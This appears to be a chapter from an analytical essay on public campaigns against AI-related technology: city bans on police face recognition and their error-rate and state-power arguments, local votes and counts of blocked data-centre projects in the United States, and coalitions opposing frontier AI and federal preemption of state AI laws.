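The best-known evidence about errors came from a study of a slightly different task. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, could tell if a face was male or female. Gebru later became a prominent critic of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, and the two sides distrust each other.

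Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 86 per cent of one of them, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves. The programs mislabelled these shares of each group:

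| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs do not fully explain the gap. The South African portraits were of consistent quality, and Microsoft's program made mistakes on them only with darker-skinned women.

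Campaigners and journalists often used the study as though it measured how often police software picks out the wrong person, which it did not. The Center Square's 2021 report *Minneapolis City Council votes to ban facial recognition for police use* attributed the study's figures to a "facial recognition study". Campaigners also had a test of actual identification from 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition program. The program wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots, and a disproportionate number of those 28 were people of colour.

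Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence cutoff of 80 per cent rather than the 99 per cent Amazon recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with such a default was dangerous, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Both had a point, since a police officer might well leave the default unchanged.

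Companies could respond to this kind of criticism by improving their products. In a 2019 follow-up study, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies from the original test had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

### San Francisco's ban

Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the city's change of policy to the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green. Police had stopped her at gunpoint after a licence-plate reader misread her plate, so the case that started the review did not involve face recognition.

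The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists 27 organisations that supported the new law. They included the racial-justice group Color of Change, the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the immigrant legal-aid group Centro Legal de la Raza, the Transgender Law Center and the Coalition on Homelessness. Local socialists and the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, also supported it. These groups would disagree about a great deal, but each could imagine the government using the technology against people it cared about.

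Their joint statement said that face recognition would have "radically and massively expanded the government's power to track and control people". It also warned of discriminatory policing and of entanglement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants. It did not mention error rates. The digital-rights group EFF, another member, did mention misidentification, but said that even if companies fixed it, real-time tracking would remain a danger.

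The law itself used both frames. In *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors found that face recognition would "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. The board made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition or any information from it. The law's opposition to other surveillance equipment, such as licence-plate readers, was conditional. Departments could use such equipment if they published an assessment of its effects and got the board's approval.

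Even the explicit part applied only to the city government. Private businesses and federally regulated facilities at the airport and port could keep using face recognition. The district attorney and sheriff could claim an exemption for their investigations.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance by eight votes to one on 14 May 2019 and confirmed it a week later. Catherine Stefani, who voted against it, said that amendments had not settled her concerns about public safety, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology", as Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use of public facial biometrics* reported.

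The city's police were not using face recognition at the time, so they had little to give up. The supervisors soon had to amend the law anyway, because many ordinary phones came with face recognition built in. City departments may now have such devices if they need them and can't get versions without face recognition.

### The bans spread and companies pause

Other cities soon followed, including Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland and Berkeley in California. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the country. The murder was a trigger event for the campaign against face recognition, much as BSE had been for the opponents of GM soya. Although the murder had no connection with the technology, it made people less willing to trust the police with a new power.

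Within three weeks, three large companies had changed their policies. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year and later extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it, which Congress has not done.

These pauses cost the companies little. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to American police, and for all three firms the police were a tiny part of the business. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling. Clearview says it has collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet, and the Federation of American Scientists describes it as one of the suppliers that American police use most. Unlike the British supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did not control enough of the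 supply to close the market.

Boston banned city use of face recognition in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, followed that September and went further than most by also restricting private businesses. In December Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17 to 2 for a ban that let police keep using the technology to find trafficked or missing children. The police said the technology had helped them rescue 12 young people that year, according to *Madison City Council bans use of face surveillance technology*. Supporters of the ban cited research on error rates and said they felt unsafe because of the colour of their skin.

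Minneapolis voted unanimously to ban face recognition in February 2021. Munira Mohamed of the ACLU told The Center Square that the city shouldn't move "from racist police officers to racist technologies", and also objected to surveilling a whole population without its consent. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) had already counted more than a dozen cities with bans.

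### Reversals and borrowed searches

Virginia was among the first places to relax its restrictions on face recognition. In 2021 it barred local police from using the technology unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. A year later the legislature gave general permission, on conditions that turned the complaint about misidentification into a standard companies could meet. A program had to find at least 98 per cent of true matches in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and perform about equally well across demographic groups.

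New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, when the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country, the council partly reversed the ban and let police use the technology to investigate violent crimes. In 2025 journalists revealed that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people for about two years, although the council had approved only narrower uses. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before their report.

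Most of the city bans appear to have survived, but police have found ways around some of them. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run photographs through facial recognition for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them* reports that San Francisco's police had done so at least five times without finding a match, and that Austin's had made 13 requests. San Francisco's law forbids departments to request such searches, though they may keep results they did not ask for. This rule is hard to enforce when only the officers who make and answer a request know about it.

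### What falling error rates changed

Face recognition has become far more accurate since the first bans. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025 errors in NIST's tests fell to a third when programs compared two good photographs, and to a fifth when they searched a large collection of mugshots. By March 2026 the best program for comparing mugshots missed one true match in 500 when set to make one false match in a million.

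Differences between groups remain. Among the ten best programs, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches happen even with excellent photographs, because some faces are alike. A program may also be worse at telling members of a group apart if its training images included too few of them.

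These ratios are uncertain. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and photographs from different countries may differ in quality or be labeled with the wrong names. One company's chief scientist told the Federation that his firm saw differences of only about 1.5 times in practice. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, points to programs in which NIST found no detectable difference and argues that bias therefore can't be inherent in the technology. That is a fair reply to the claim that bias is inherent, but it doesn't help a person whose local police use a worse program.

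Better software also does not prevent every wrongful arrest. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, explains in the presentation *Face Recognition* that many police systems return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the offender isn't in the collection, every candidate is innocent and an officer must reject them all. People are poor at comparing strangers' faces, especially when tired or untrained.

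Police also search with much worse pictures than those NIST uses. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. A white grandmother from Tennessee also spent nearly six months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

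So the misidentification frame lost some of its force, but mainly as an argument for a ban. An average error rate from 2018 is now a poor guide to current software, and legislators can respond to it by setting a technical standard, as Virginia's did. Cases with named victims are harder to answer, but they tend to lead to rules about how police use the software rather than bans. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, a Black man whom police wrongly arrested for theft, forbids arrests based on a face match alone.

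### Immigration raids and local cameras

The argument about state power never depended on error rates, but it still failed in Virginia and New Orleans, where fear of crime seems to have mattered more. The argument became stronger again in 2025 and 2026, when ICE was using face recognition to identify people and check their immigration status.

Milwaukee police had been asking other agencies to run face recognition searches for years, and were considering giving a company 2.5 million mugshots in return for free use of its software. On 5 February 2026, residents testified against the technology for more than three hours before the Fire and Police Commission, which could order the police chief to stop using it. The department halted all use the next day, citing public concern, "particularly in light of national circumstances" (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition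 Technology*).

Residents had used both frames. Some talked about false matches, while James Stein of the ACLU said that the technology "changes the relationship between the public and the government". Commissioner Krissie Fung raised the financial cost of wrongful arrests, citing the $300,000 that Detroit had paid in a settlement. The police union objected that the department should have adopted safeguards instead of removing the tool, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*.

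Campaigns against licence-plate readers offer another comparison, because these cameras read number plates rather than faces, so opponents cannot object that they work worse on darker skin. In October 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously to ban them, subject to the mayor's signature. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, a sponsor, said the city had to protect residents from federal "government overreach" and named ICE, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026). Police said the cameras had helped solve murders and rapes, and Piedmont-Smith accepted that losing the cameras was a concern.

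San Diego's council also voted unanimously to end its use of plate readers, after earlier attempts had failed. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* attributed the vote to growing national attention to misuse, such as an officer elsewhere stalking a former girlfriend. It also mentioned lawsuits by two men who said police had arrested them after a false identification, and by a third whom police had shot. Misidentification can evidently help a campaign even without a claim about race.

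It is hard to say how much the argument about state power achieved by itself. Immigration raids made the danger concrete for many people just as the software was improving, so federal policy may explain the shift in emphasis better than NIST's results do. Cities that fear federal agents as much but have worse crime might also decide differently, as New Orleans did in 2022.

The European Union's AI Act regulates live face recognition more strictly than searches of recorded images. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a serious and imminent threat, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act's preamble cites both the feeling of constant surveillance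 and the risk of biased errors. The Act treats searches of recorded images as high-risk but does not ban them, although most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States began with such searches.

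## Data centres in the United States

Towns and counties have little power over AI models, but they can often refuse permission for the data centres that run them. These are large buildings full of computers, and those for AI use so much electricity that developers describe their size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A single AI campus can need more than 1 GW, while New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW. Developers usually need new zoning, a permit or a tax agreement from local officials, which gives those officials a veto point.

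Voters can also remove those officials from office. In June 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the following month. By November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, had removed every town council member who backed an Amazon data centre.

### Counting blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures on local opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The researchers look through local news, government filings, petitions and social media for data centre projects that have met organised resistance. Miquel Vila, who wrote one of the Data Center Watch reports, told WIRED (2025) that no client pays for the work.

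Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if officials refused it or the developer withdrew it because of opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition upset the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. In both cases, it adds the project's whole announced value to the total. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed six blocked projects worth $18 billion and ten delayed ones worth $46 billion. The research ran from May 2024 to March 2025, but the report covers about two years of disputes.

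The later figures in the table come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*, and from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two figures for the whole of 2025, $152 billion and $156 billion.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
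| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

A few very large projects make up most of the early totals. A plan in Arizona that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 accounted for $14 billion of the first $18 billion blocked. By August, Tract had announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. The $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court, made up more than half of the delayed total. A project in Santa Clara, California, also counted as delayed because the city took five extra months to approve it.

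Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, because power supply, regulation and the market also hold projects up. Vila added that companies were planning far more data centres than before, so more communities had something to oppose, and that press attention may have encouraged them. But the number of opposition groups also more than doubled in three months, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026).

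Other counts differ considerably. Heatmap Pro, a data service that also tracks these disputes, found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their value, so the true sum may be higher. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that Relae counted just 16 stopped projects in the same three months. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives a value of $64 billion, apparently from the same count. All the counts show cancellations rising, but they differ too much to establish how much investment opponents had stopped.

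### The votes of November 2026

Residents began to put data centres to local votes in 2026. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one for new hurdles to such developments. Builders were already working there on a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, and business groups challenged the measure in court. In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted for a permanent ban. Several neighbouring cities had adopted moratoria, and Alhambra had banned data centres through its zoning code, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

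On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and limits won in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a count from the election site Ballotpedia in which limits won in 46 of 47. Ballotpedia counts measures on any ballot in 2026, so the extra results presumably come from votes on other dates, such as those in Port Washington and Monterey Park. It had found at least 50 measures for the year, a few of them still undecided.

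Trackers also disagree about what counts as a single measure. WOWO, an Indiana radio station, reports that 18 Ohio communities voted on data centres, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 21 restrictions in the state. The city of Wilmington voted on four separate zoning changes, which would account for the whole difference. Every count includes only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

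The measures ranged from pauses of 180 days to permanent bans. Some required a public vote on large projects. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), which also lists votes due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December.

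The movement's record of 40 wins in 41 votes somewhat exaggerates its strength, because communities voted only where someone cared enough to get a measure onto the ballot. Polls still suggest that most places would have voted the same way. In August 2026, 75 per cent of Americans in a Heatmap Pro poll said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from roughly half a year earlier.

### A power station without a customer

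Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas power station on 46 acres in Upper Sandusky, a small city in a farming area of north-west Ohio. The station was part of a project worth nearly $1 billion, and Smartland hoped to sell the electricity directly to a data centre on 100 acres next door. Smartland said it would not build or run the data centre itself, and that whoever did would still need the city's approval.

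Local organisers against the plan, including Angela Huffman, president of the advocacy group Farm Action, worried about farmland and the strain on local infrastructure. They proposed a city charter amendment banning data centres, which a later council could not simply repeal as it could an ordinary zoning rule. Nearly 77 per cent of voters approved the amendment, WOWO reports. Smartland said it respected the vote and would take time to consider the result.

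At the same time, a group called Conserve Ohio was campaigning to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 MW. The amendment needed more than 400,000 signatures by 1 July to reach the 2026 ballot and did not qualify, so the group is now aiming for 2027. In the meantime, nine Ohio communities passed measures modelled on its proposal.

A cap of 25 MW is meant to block huge campuses but allow ordinary data centres, such as those that store a hospital's records. Smartland's power station alone could have supplied six times that much. Critics quoted in the National Law Review say the figure has no clear technical basis, is hard to measure and reflects outdated ideas of the average data centre's size. The cap may not keep AI out either. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have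 been looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW because their larger ones face delays.

Voters in Piqua, a city in western Ohio, banned data centres by two to one. They also recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners, all of whom had approved a project for Meta a year earlier.

### Who joined

Opposition to data centres comes mostly from small groups that form around one proposal and have no staff. Larger organisations provide lawyers and lobbyists. The first big alliance, the Data Center Reform Coalition, formed in 2023 in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. It soon had 41 member organisations, including conservation groups and homeowners' associations. People who care about Civil War battlefields are among its natural allies, because developers wanted to build beside two of the sites.

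Electricity customers are a much larger group, and most of them never join a campaign. In November 2025 Georgia elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates its electricity companies, the party's first statewide wins for state office in nearly two decades. One of them, Peter Hubbard, told WIRED that voters' main concern was affordability, with data centres a very close second.

In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups including Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over air pollution and the lack of public oversight at its data centre. The Virginia coalition and the Oregon recall both came before xAI arrived there, so the dates don't support Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities, in tracing the national struggle largely to Memphis. But the Memphis campaign connected data centres to a much older movement against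 putting polluting industry in Black neighbourhoods. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 per cent of voters chose to restrict data centres.

The Indigenous Environmental Network joined other groups in calling for a three-year moratorium on data centres on tribal lands, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The network had earlier helped to recruit the Saami Council to oppose Harvard's solar geoengineering balloon experiment.

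Politicians from both parties have opposed data centres. Data Center Watch found that 55 per cent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large proposed projects in their districts were Republicans. Developers had mostly chosen Republican states, which helps explain the majority. Republicans tended to object to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental damage, but both worried about the electricity grid, and they could vote against the same project without agreeing on much else.

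Owners of existing data centres may also profit from the restrictions. The National Law Review expects that they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. They could therefore be bootleggers in Yandle's sense, but nothing suggests that they helped the campaigners. The industry's main lobby group, the Data Center Coalition, argues against the restrictions.

### Bills, water and secrecy

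The complaint about electricity bills probably reached the most people. A large data centre may need new power lines and power stations, and unless regulators assign the cost to its owner, the electricity company spreads it over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said of such costs, "It doesn't go to the developer." The complaint is an injustice frame about money, in which households pay costs for some of the richest companies in the world. Tax breaks, such as North Dakota's sales tax exemption for the computers and cooling systems at Harwood, fit the same frame.

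The argument about water applies less consistently. Some data centres evaporate a lot of water to cool their machines, and Tom's Hardware describes one that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. Other designs recirculate the same water, and Microsoft says its newest data centres need no more than a restaurant. Water use can therefore be a serious local risk, particularly in dry places, but it is a poor objection to data centres in general.

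Money can't fully compensate people for the loss of farmland and open country, just as it can't fully compensate the opponents of housebuilding in Clare's example for changes to English villages. Companies could, however, easily have avoided secrecy. They often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not learn which company is coming or what it plans. Firms have ordinary commercial reasons for this, such as keeping land prices down, but the secrecy gave opponents a complaint that required no knowledge of engineering, much as Harvard's silence had at Kiruna.

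Environmental racism is the most explicit of these injustice frames, since it refers to both the people harmed and a history of similar harms. The best evidence for it again concerns xAI, which, according to Tom's Hardware, powered a second data centre with 59 unpermitted gas turbines that released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi.

None of these complaints is about what AI does. Huffman says she does not oppose AI or development in general. She says the industry has ignored local interests, while tax incentives and limited public hearings gave it an advantage. Michael Swartz, who organised the measure in Harwood, is a software developer. The campaigners often explicitly oppose a building and rarely the technology inside it. Capital B cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in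 their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result does not show which one concerned them.

### Jobs and tax revenue

The industry's case is also about money. The Data Center Coalition says that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023 and contributed $162 billion in taxes. Jobs "supported" usually include those at suppliers and in the shops where employees spend their wages. A town that approves one data centre mostly gets construction work for a few years and a much smaller permanent staff.

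But data centres can bring in a lot of tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data centre buildings, which provided roughly $1.2 billion in property tax in the financial year 2026, or 39 per cent of the county's budget. The electricity company Entergy claims that Meta's payments for power in Louisiana will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warns that communities that reject projects will miss such benefits.

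This argument won in Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Applied Digital had begun building a $3 billion campus there in September 2025, about three weeks after residents learned of it. Swartz's group proposed a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects, and in three days it collected 91 signatures, more than twice the number it needed. The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure. One councillor feared that the company would take its site out of the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. About three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected the measure. Swartz complained that officials had reworded it, and he told The Straits Times' *US midterms* that with that wording "even I would've voted no". The campus was well under way by the time of the vote, so passing the measure could have cost the town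 revenue but could hardly have removed the buildings.

Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Ashburn, in Loudoun County, and planned four data centres there. In October 2026, after widespread opposition, it agreed never to build any on the site and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing (Freedom Bunker, *Data Center Alley Goes Dark*, 2026). Loudoun already had 233 data centres, so it could refuse another without much effect on its budget.

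Money did not decide the other votes either. Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, not counting the AI industry's spending on congressional races. In 2026 the campaigners warned that data centres would raise household bills. Food companies had used the same warning in 2012 to help defeat GM labelling in California.

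### Three delayed projects

Most data centre construction is going ahead. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that local moratoria and New York's statewide pause are likely to delay only about 2.3 GW of capacity, while companies expect to open 38 GW in 2027 alone. The figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, which published them on X. Nearly all of the measures that the headline calls bans are temporary pauses.

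SemiAnalysis compared each restriction on data centres with the records of thousands of projects, partly with AI agents. About 21 GW of planned capacity was in places with a moratorium, but most of it was unaffected because the moratorium did not cover the site, expired too soon or exempted existing approvals. Michigan had 45 local moratoria that had almost no effect. In Texas, a moratorium did not apply to a planned SpaceX data centre because the city of Brownsville had removed the land from its limits.

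Under the doctrine of vested rights, developers who have gone far enough with a lawful project may also finish it under the old rules when new ones are passed. In some states a complete application is enough, while others require a permit and substantial spending on the work. A ban therefore has most effect on projects that nobody has yet applied to build, and the threat of one encourages companies to apply early.

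Data Center Watch's billions and SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW can both be roughly right, because SemiAnalysis measured only the effect of moratoria, while Data Center Watch also counts refusals, lawsuits and withdrawals. Tract withdrew in Arizona and Amazon in Ashburn without a moratorium forcing them to. The forecasts also leave out projects that were unlikely to be built. SemiAnalysis excludes speculative announcements from its timelines, and the consultancy Rystad Energy expects companies to build only 121 of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027 to 2030. Opponents could therefore defeat many announced projects without changing either forecast.

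Builders had already started putting up the structures for 22 of the 38 GW due in 2027. Most projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened later, so SemiAnalysis's figure is of little use for judging the effect in 2029 or 2030. Some of the defeated projects moved elsewhere. Archie Hall of The Economist guesses that local resistance will affect where data centres go more than whether companies build them.

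Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images and found that developers started building 8.4 GW of data centres between July and September 2026, down 28 per cent from the spring. But October was the second-busiest month on record, and 58 GW was under construction, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Shortages of power and grid equipment cause many delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

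States could do more than towns. Maine's governor vetoed a pause the legislature had passed, but New York's governor imposed one. In September the Texas environmental regulator, on Governor Greg Abbott's orders, stopped issuing permits for data centres. Abbott lost the November election, and the regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that her pause would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027, and that pauses lasting another year would delay more than 10 GW.

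Rystad Energy expects new payment rules to have a longer-lasting effect than the pauses. From January 2027, Virginia will require large data centres to commit to buying power for 14 years and to provide up to $1.5 million per megawatt as security. Similar rules already apply in states with more than half of the planned capacity, and both parties support them. The rules largely address the complaint about electricity bills, but they would not protect the farmland around Upper Sandusky.

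## Campaigns against frontier AI and superintelligence

A town that refuses a data centre does not change what AI models can do. Opponents of the models themselves have no planning board to appeal to, because a company can train a model wherever it has computers and sell it almost everywhere, so they have appealed to companies, legislatures and voters. Since 2023 they have changed their demands several times, and their partners even more.

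### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who then founded his own AI company, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn recounts. No leading laboratory paused. The letter expressed explicit but temporary opposition and used a risk frame. The signatories objected to unelected technology leaders making decisions for everyone, but they accused no particular company of wrongdoing.

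That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It framed the issue purely as one of risk, without naming a culprit or making a specific demand, which presumably made it easy for them to sign.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in the same year, wants an international halt to training the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can make them safe. This too is explicit opposition based on risk, though some members also make accusations against AI companies. In Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US compares AI companies to Exxon, which he says knowingly lied about fossil fuels. He also criticises colleagues who still think of some AI companies as the good guys.

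PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and its protests have often been very small. Its American director, Holly Elmore, said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". To attract more attention, a few other activists went on hunger strike in 2025, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. They directed their demands at the companies rather than at governments.

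Most people who worried about frontier AI had preferred to work from inside laboratories, ministries and think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and some of the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has delayed parts of the Act.

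In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Governments would keep the ban until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement explicitly opposed the technology but set conditions for ending the ban, rather like the Saami Council's demand for global consensus before any geoengineering research. It still framed the issue mainly as one of risk, but the risks now included the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity as well as extinction. Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed it alongside some of the most cited AI researchers.

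The new target did not include ordinary AI products, so a union member who used a chatbot at work could support the October statement without contradiction. That was harder with a demand to stop all training above the level of GPT-4.

### Unions, churches and Steve Bannon

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the institute helped coordinate in March 2026, went much further in the same direction. Its 34 principles cover human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. According to Dawn, its measures include mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on treating AI systems as legal persons, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. These are mostly conditions on how companies may build and sell AI. The frame is closer to injustice, since Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused a few very powerful companies of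 a "race to replace" human workers.

The endorsers listed on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, a parents' group and PauseAI. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Bannon also endorsed it. In the same month the institute began an $8 million advertising campaign in five states with the slogan "Protect What's Human".

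The religious version of the argument already had an audience. Joe Allen, a former concert rigger and a regular on Bannon's podcast, tours churches warning that a technological elite wants to replace God with AI. Gold, in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, describes him addressing several hundred people at a Dallas megachurch whose pastor is an ally of Trump. One listener, a keen Trump supporter, told her that she feared job losses and wanted development to slow down. Allen blames an elite for violating the proper order of things, which makes his argument an injustice frame that partly resembles the "Frankenfoods" objection to GM crops.

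The institute then scheduled a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the announced speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, union leaders, an archbishop and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears. Bannon told Curi that "oligarchs" had lied about the dangers. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, wanted politicians to give safety the same importance as innovation. Another speaker, Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. These demands were conditional, and the speakers used injustice frames that identified culprits and victims. Coxon could testify about risk as an insider, as former defence officials had done for the disarmament movement.

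The coalition grew as its demands became more varied and its accusations more direct, but the new frame may not be what attracted the partners. AI products had also spread into schools, workplaces and children's bedrooms since 2023, which gave teachers, actors and parents their own complaints.

Some people who worry about extinction think these partners will do more harm than good. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a mass movement would be taken over by people with simplistic ideas and promote unworkable policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer he thought the two sides could barely agree on the facts about data centre water use, for example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, replied that experts underestimate the public, but she too doubted that Hollywood writers, data centre opponents and safety researchers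 could agree on one goal.

Campaigners against frontier AI and superintelligence have not yet needed to agree on a single priority. They can sign a declaration with 34 principles while each caring about only a few of them, but a bill in Congress would force them to choose which principles to put first.

### The fight over state laws

The broadest alliance formed to oppose federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Congress had passed no general AI law, so states had begun to write their own, and much of the industry wanted these preempted. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, added a measure to the 2025 budget bill that would have denied states access to $500 million in federal funds if they regulated AI companies heavily. Democrats argued that the wording also endangered a much larger broadband programme. In July 2025 the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

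Republican leaders tried again that December, through the annual defence bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that they gave up after fierce opposition from Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and threatening to withhold some of their broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order was attacked by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, Bannon and many civil society groups.

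These opponents disagreed about what an AI law should contain, but DeSantis and Newsom only had to agree that their states should be free to write one. Their demand was conditional at most, since nobody was asking companies to stop anything. They complained that the federal government wanted to protect rich companies from the people's elected representatives.

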